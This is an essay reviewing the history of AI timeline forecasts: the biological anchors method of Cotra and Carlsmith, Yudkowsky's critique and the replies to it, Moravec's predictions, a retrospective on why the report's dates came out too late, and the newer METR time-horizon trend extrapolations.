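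Carlsmith also reworked Moravec's comparison with the retina. Moravec's estimate, which covered only the detection of edges and motion, is too low because the retina also anticipates movement, signals when an expected stimulus fails to appear and adapts to different lighting. Neural networks that predict the output of a whole retina need roughly 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP/s, against Moravec's 10<sup>9</sup>. The brain is equivalent to between a thousand and a million retinas, depending on whether one compares volume, neurons, energy or something else. Scaling up Moravec's figure therefore gives 10<sup>12</sup> to 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s for the brain, while scaling up the networks' figure gives 10<sup>16</sup> to 10<sup>20</sup>. Carlsmith took the higher numbers as only weak evidence that his main range was too low, because the networks may do far more arithmetic than the task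 requires.

These are estimates of what would be sufficient. Carlsmith compared the exercise to counting the bricks in the only bridge you have ever seen. That many bricks are enough for a bridge, but somebody might build one with fewer.

### From one brain to a training run

The 1990s forecasters could not predict when the software would be ready, so they assumed a delay *L* between having the hardware and knowing what to run on it. Carlsmith pointed out that training changes this, because it turns computation and data into software that nobody knows how to write by hand. Cotra could therefore treat much of the missing software as additional computation, moving most of *L* into *B*, the computing power required.

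She considered four kinds of anchor:

- A human lifetime: the operations a brain performs between birth and adulthood.
- A neural network of about the brain's size, trained by the methods of 2020.
- The genome: a network with about as many parameters as the human genome has bytes.
- Evolution: all the operations performed by the nervous systems of all our ancestors and the animals that lived alongside them.

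Cotra gave most of the weight in her forecast to the networks of brain size. The computation needed to train them depends on how long each training example lasts, which Cotra called the horizon. An example that can be scored within a second takes little computation, while one that consists of a year-long project requires running the model for a year. Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, quotes the report's figures as 10<sup>16</sup> operations a second for the network and 10<sup>13</sup> training updates. Multiplying them by the horizon gives the following totals.

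| Horizon | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| One second | 10<sup>29</sup> |
| One hour | 4 × 10<sup>32</sup> |
| One day | 9 × 10<sup>33</sup> |
| One year | 3 × 10<sup>36</sup> |

The evolutionary anchor is larger still. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective by the blogger Scott Alexander, puts it at 10<sup>45</sup> FLOP, nearly all of it performed by nematode worms because they are so numerous.

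Cotra gave the anchors a combined weight of 90 percent and reserved the other 10 percent for the possibility that all of them were far too low. The median of the resulting distribution was near 10<sup>35</sup> FLOP, about twelve orders of magnitude more than was used to train GPT-3.

The rest of the model turns this distribution into dates. Let *B* be the training compute that 2020 methods would need, *S* the dollars somebody would spend on one training run in a given year, *H* the operations a dollar buys that year, and *A* the factor by which methods have become more efficient since 2020. The run is affordable when *B* ≤ *S* × *H* × *A*. The probability for each year is the share of the distribution that meets this condition.

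The chance of transformative AI was estimated at 10 percent by 2031, 50 percent by 2052 and almost 80 percent by 2100. It could never have risen above 90 percent, however cheap computing became, because of the reserved 10 percent. The fan wiki entry *Ajeya Cotra* repeats the figures for 2031 and 2052.

### Passing the lifetime anchor

The lifetime anchor is the only one that a training run has clearly exceeded. A brain running at 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s performs about 10<sup>24</sup> operations in its first 32 years, or roughly a billion seconds. Training GPT-3 in 2020 took a little under a third of that. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, or 20 times the anchor, and that Grok 4, the largest run it lists, took 5 × 10<sup>26</sup>, or 500 times the anchor.

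The anchor is as uncertain as the figure for the brain:

| Brain (FLOP/s) | One lifetime (FLOP) | When the largest training runs passed it |
|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>13</sup> | 10<sup>22</sup> | Before GPT-3 |
| 10<sup>15</sup> | 10<sup>24</sup> | Between GPT-3 (2020) and GPT-4 (2023) |
| 10<sup>17</sup> | 10<sup>26</sup> | 2025 |
| 10<sup>21</sup> | 10<sup>30</sup> | Not yet: 2,000 times Grok 4 |

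By any estimate in Carlsmith's main range, AI developers have already used as much computation to train a single model as a human brain performs in a lifetime, and no model has yet changed society as the industrial revolution did. If 10<sup>17</sup> operations per second is enough to match the brain, a lifetime's worth of operations is not sufficient with the methods developers have used.

Training a network might take more computation than a child's brain performs while growing up, for two reasons. A newborn's brain already has a structure shaped by a very long period of evolution, whereas a network starts from random numbers. The training method may also learn less from each operation than a child does. Cotra's other anchors are meant to account for these differences, the first by counting the computation performed by evolution and the second by estimating how much computation present methods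 would need to train a brain-sized network.

Passing the anchor does fit the looser claim that AI would become interesting at roughly brain-like quantities of computation. Language models went from a curiosity to a mass product in the same three years in which training runs passed 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. Nobody could have deduced that from the anchor alone, but someone who held the looser claim would have been right about the decade.

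### Yudkowsky's twenty watts

By 2021 Yudkowsky had been calling Moore's law a red herring for more than ten years. He wrote his reply to Cotra as a dialogue in which he argues with an imaginary Moravec in 1988, an anonymous forecaster in 2006 and Open Philanthropy in 2020, and makes much the same objection to each.

Yudkowsky argued that brains and chips use computation in completely different ways, just as they use energy in different ways. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would conclude that AI will arrive when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. He thought comparing watts seems silly and comparing operations seems reasonable only because we know how brains and chips consume energy but don't know how brains, or future AIs, consume computation.

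He accepted that computing power matters. In his account, the date AI arrives depends on how much computing is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing they need at each level of knowledge. Available computing rises, the computing required falls as knowledge grows, and AI arrives when the two meet. Forecasters can plot only the available computing. The brain shows how much computing natural selection happened to need, which measures neither what people know nor how much computing they need at a given level of knowledge.

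The 20-watt comparison shows that matching one of the brain's resources proves nothing in general. It is less convincing as evidence that computation is as uninformative as energy. Computers have drawn more than 20 watts since the 1940s, so a forecast anchored to energy would have been wrong by at least eighty years. It had no sound basis, because giving a program more electricity does not make it better, whereas giving it more computation often does. Chess programs, speech recognition and language models all improved as they used more computation, which is a reason to take operations more seriously than watts even without knowing how the brain works.

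Yudkowsky's more specific attack was on the parameter *A*. Cotra had assumed that better methods would halve the computation needed every two to three years. He wrote that this rate, applied to the past, implies that somebody could have trained a pre-2017 kind of network to the level of GPT-2 with only about twice the computing, or built a professional-level Go program from 2006 methods with 8 to 16 times as much computing as AlphaGo. He found both absurd. He was probably right about the first, since Gundlach and colleagues found at least an eightfold gap between the older LSTM networks and transformers.

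Yudkowsky concluded from this that whatever method seems most efficient today will look wasteful later, because knowledge accumulates and researchers look for methods that need less computation. The 2006 forecaster had estimated that AI would take about 10<sup>43</sup> operations, the number needed to repeat evolution, because he knew of no better method. Gradient descent, which adjusts a network's parameters step by step to reduce its errors, then cut that requirement by a factor of about 10<sup>10</sup>. Yudkowsky expected more such reductions before 2050, so he thought Cotra's dates were too late.

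But his imaginary opponents point out that this is hard to reconcile with his main argument. If the anchors give no information about when AI will arrive, they can't be a predictable overestimate either. He admitted that the objection had some merit and made two separate claims instead, that we can learn very little from the method and that, on his own view of the field, its dates were too late.

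### Platt's law

Yudkowsky also criticised the report with an old joke, that forecasts always put the arrival of AI about thirty years away. Charles Platt, whom Vinge cited in 1993, had made the same observation, and the 2020 report's median of roughly 2050 fit the pattern. Yudkowsky suspected that thirty years is what sounds reasonable to forecasters, and that a model with enough adjustable parameters will tend to produce that figure.

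The forecasts in this history follow the law only loosely.

| Forecast | Expected date | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1978, given a crash programme | 1988 at the earliest | 10 |
| Moravec, 1988 | 2028 | 40 |
| Vinge, 1993 | 2005–2030 | 12–37 |
| Moravec, 1998 | 2038 | 40 |
| Yudkowsky, 1999 | 2020 | 21 |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | 2029 | 24 |
| Cotra, 2020 | 2052 (median) | 32 |

Moravec's forecasts of 1988 and 1998 are the best evidence that predicted dates for human-level AI recede as time passes, since his date moved back ten years in ten years. Kurzweil's are the best evidence against this, because in 2024 he still expected human-level AI by 2029, only five years away. A fixed date like his can be tested, while one that recedes as fast as time passes is evidence about the forecaster.

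A participant in the forum discussion *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* recalls that Cotra's was the only Open Philanthropy report with a median of thirty years, and that one other report gave a much later date and another a much earlier one. The participant still agrees that "about thirty years" was a fair summary of what the organisation believed around 2020. In the dialogue, the imaginary Open Philanthropy objects that a sound method could have given 2050 no matter what year it was used, and that it could be a coincidence that the report was written in 2020. Yudkowsky answers only that people keep trying such methods and that they have never worked.

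### Shulman and Christiano reply

The researcher Carl Shulman replied in the discussion below the essay. He wrote that AI progress depends on computing, human research and time, and that computing has changed the most, by many powers of ten, while research staff has changed by only a few. He argued that a forecaster who can model only one input should therefore model computing. He added that even rough anchors limit the possibilities. Evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so requirements far above the total computing evolution used deserve little weight. The idea that a computer weaker than an insect's brain would be enough also deserves little weight.

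Shulman also concluded that the chance of AI in any given year should be unusually high while spending grows rapidly and lower afterwards, if the requirement is anywhere in the range that spending passes through. Companies were raising their spending so quickly that they would cover a large share of the remaining powers of ten within about a decade, after which growth would have to slow.

Other readers pointed out a weakness in this defence, which is that some methods stop improving no matter how much computing they get. A support vector machine, an older kind of learning program, will not match a modern image classifier with any amount of computing. If the methods of 2020 level off before 10<sup>35</sup> FLOP, it is unclear what it means to say that AI needs that much computing with those methods. One reply was that every method has a range in which extra computing helps, and that researchers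 have so far found a new method each time the old one stopped improving, so the overall relation between computing and ability stays fairly smooth. This describes the past reasonably well, but it is also an assumption about future inventions, and Yudkowsky had said that nobody could predict when those would come.

Paul Christiano, who works on AI alignment and said he had only skimmed the essay, had a simpler objection. He argued that one can't say a method never works without comparing it to another. As far as he could see, forecasts based on brain-like quantities of computing had done better than the alternatives available at the time, including Yudkowsky's. The essay itself offers some support for this, since it quotes Yudkowsky's 1999 estimate of 2020 for a self-improving AI and mentions that he once owned a T-shirt painted with "Singularity 2005".

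In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky agreed with most of the particular criticisms he had heard but still valued the method, because he used it to set rough limits on the date and not to predict it exactly. Yudkowsky had already rejected even this more modest use. The anchors bound the date only if a brain-sized network trained by present methods would reach human level, and he thought it probably would not. He guessed that the GPT design, scaled up to brain size, would level off not far beyond GPT-3.

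### What Moravec's 1988 book predicted

Christiano and others also accused Yudkowsky of misreading *Mind Children*. Yudkowsky's essay opens with Moravec predicting strong AI around 2010 and treats this as the first in a series of failed predictions.

The 2010 date in *Mind Children* (Moravec, 1988) applies only to its hardware forecast for a $10 million supercomputer. A catalogue description of the book gives forty years for machines to reach human equivalence. Ten years later, Moravec (1998) likewise wrote in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Preface* that the book had "rescheduled" humanlike performance for $10,000 personal computers in forty years, which means 2028.

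Yudkowsky's reading depends on the extra assumption that AI must follow as soon as any machine is powerful enough. Moravec had rejected that assumption by the mid-1980s, because he no longer believed that anyone would give AI researchers a supercomputer. So the critics are right about the text. As of October 2026, the date that Moravec did predict has not yet arrived, so the essay loses its first example of the trick failing.

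The argument about knowledge still holds after the correction, because Moravec had no trend for how quickly people would work out what to run. In the preface, he called his schedule "probably too bold in the short run and too timid in the long run". He had hoped for household robots in the decade after *Mind Children*, but the companies he was counting on had failed for lack of customers.

### Why the 2050s came to look too late

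By 2022 Cotra had moved her own median to 2040, twelve years earlier than the report's. In 2023 Tom Davidson changed the model so that AI systems speed up the research that improves them, and his median moved from 2053 to 2043. By 2026 most forecasters Alexander surveys in Astral Codex Ten expected human-level AI between the late 2020s and the 2040s. The report had given less than a 10 percent chance to dates as early as the middle of that discussion.

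Alexander traces the error using figures that John Crox compiled in 2025 from Epoch AI's data. Cotra and Davidson had predicted the growth in spending and the fall in hardware prices fairly well. But they had ignored that training runs would get longer, and they had assumed that methods would become about 30 percent more efficient each year, when Epoch's figure was 200 percent. In total, effective compute (operations multiplied by the efficiency of the methods) grew 10.7-fold a year, instead of the 3.6-fold they had expected.

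A rough calculation shows how much each mistake mattered. It assumes that compute grows at a constant rate and has to cover the twelve powers of ten between GPT-3 and 10<sup>35</sup> FLOP.

| Growth in computing per year | Growth in efficiency per year | Combined | Date reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.8 times (expected) | 1.3 times (expected) | 3.6 times | 2042 |
| 3.6 times (measured) | 1.3 times (expected) | 4.7 times | 2038 |
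| 2.8 times (expected) | 3.0 times (measured) | 8.3 times | 2033 |
| 3.6 times (measured) | 3.0 times (measured) | 10.7 times | 2032 |

The efficiency of methods accounts for most of the difference. The first row is ten years earlier than Cotra's median, probably because she expected spending to slow as it became a noticeable share of the economy. Crox, using Davidson's model with its feedback, got 2030. The choice of anchor hardly matters by comparison. A thousandfold error in the requirement moves the date by about five years at the slow rate and by less than three at the fast one. Alexander notes that dropping every anchor except a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days would leave the forecast almost unchanged.

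Cotra had warned readers that, of the model's four components, this was the one she had "spent the least time thinking about". Her main source was Hernandez and Brown's finding that the computation needed to match AlexNet halved about every 16 months. She chose a longer halving time because researchers can optimise directly for a narrow benchmark but, she argued, could not do so for a transformative model, which did not yet exist. Such a model might also need progress on several separate problems at once. If she had kept the 16-month figure, efficiency would have grown 1.7-fold a year and the first row of the table would read 2038.

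Alexander explains the error by saying that AlexNet's level of performance had become an easy target by 2019, and that efficiency improves much faster at the frontier. Work by Gundlach and colleagues partly supports this. Cotra's rate compounds to a factor of about 18 between 2012 and 2023, which is not too far from the gain they measured in small models but far below their extrapolation to the largest ones. Cotra probably underestimated how fast efficiency improves, but because that extrapolation is shaky, it is still uncertain by how much.

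Two earlier critics had come close to the problem. The pseudonymous blogger Nostalgebraist called the model a wrapper around the assumption that Moore's law would continue, and added, almost in passing, that its forecast for better methods rested on a single paper about image classifiers. The second point turned out to matter more. Marius Hobbhahn, who also expected methods to improve faster, objected that Cotra had used one fixed number for such rates instead of a range. Using ranges would have given early dates a higher probability.

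Alexander concludes that the approach was sound except for one bad parameter. That may be too generous, because the corrected model has not yet passed a test. It gives a date in the early 2030s, which forecasters in 2026 find believable for other reasons. Nothing that has happened so far would show whether the true requirement is 10<sup>30</sup> FLOP or 10<sup>40</sup>. By the faster estimate of software progress, Grok 4's training run was equivalent to about 10<sup>29</sup> FLOP with 2020 methods, which is the one-second anchor in the table of horizons. That anchor now looks too low, but the run is not evidence against the others.

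Yudkowsky's record is mixed too. He was right that Cotra's dates were too late, but he expected a new kind of method to bring them forward. Alexander finds no such change as of 2026, only earlier results from the same approach. Language models did not level off just beyond GPT-3, although developers have changed how they build them enough that nobody has run the exact experiment Yudkowsky described.

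### Extending the line of measured ability

Forecasters have since turned to a more direct method. They measure what AI systems can do and extend that trend, leaving out the brain altogether. The measure they use most comes from METR, a research organisation that tests AI models. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, gives the same tasks to a model, and finds the length of task that the model completes half the time. This length is the model's time horizon. (Cotra used the word for how far ahead a model must be trained to plan, which is a property of the training and not a test result.)

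METR (January 2026), in *Time Horizon 1.1*, put the horizon at about three and a half minutes for GPT-4 and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in late 2025. The horizon had doubled about every 196 days since 2019, and every 89 days since 2024. METR (March 2026), in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, corrected its method, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20 percent. A 20 percent reduction is a third of a doubling, or about a month of progress at the 89-day rate.

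This approach avoids the worst problems of the older one. It does not require estimating the brain's computing power or converting neurons to operations. The result already reflects hardware, budgets and better methods, so nobody has to estimate them separately, and an error like Cotra's cannot arise. It also needs no delay *L*, because METR counts an ability only once a model has it.

Alexander links the steeper trend that began around 2024 to models that do extra computation before they answer. Choosing a doubling time is hard because the faster pace may last or may be a one-time gain. Forecasters faced the same problem with chips in the late 1990s.

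The forecaster must also decide which horizon would count as transformative, a threshold that replaces the brain's computing power in earlier forecasts. According to Alexander, the forecasting group AI Futures guessed that AI would begin to improve itself seriously at a horizon between a few weeks and a few months, though the value might differ on METR's own scale. METR tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026 and put its horizon at 16 hours at least. If the guess means 120 to 500 hours of work, the lower threshold is about three doublings from 16 hours and the upper one about five. At 89 days per doubling, AI would reach them in December 2026 and the middle of 2027. At 196 days, it would reach them in the autumn of 2027 and late 2028. As with Moravec's dates, the doubling time makes more difference than the threshold.

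Succeeding half the time is also a low standard for replacing a worker, and timed tasks with clear scoring leave out much of what people do in a job. Measurements are nearing the top of the scale, and METR (May 2026), in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, calls those above 16 hours unreliable with its present tasks. Longer tasks are expensive to build because each takes days or weeks of paid work by skilled people.

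A line through test results also doesn't show what causes the trend. A forecaster who models chips and budgets can work out in advance what would happen to training compute if companies stopped raising their spending. Extending METR's line would reveal the slowdown only once the next few models had been tested.
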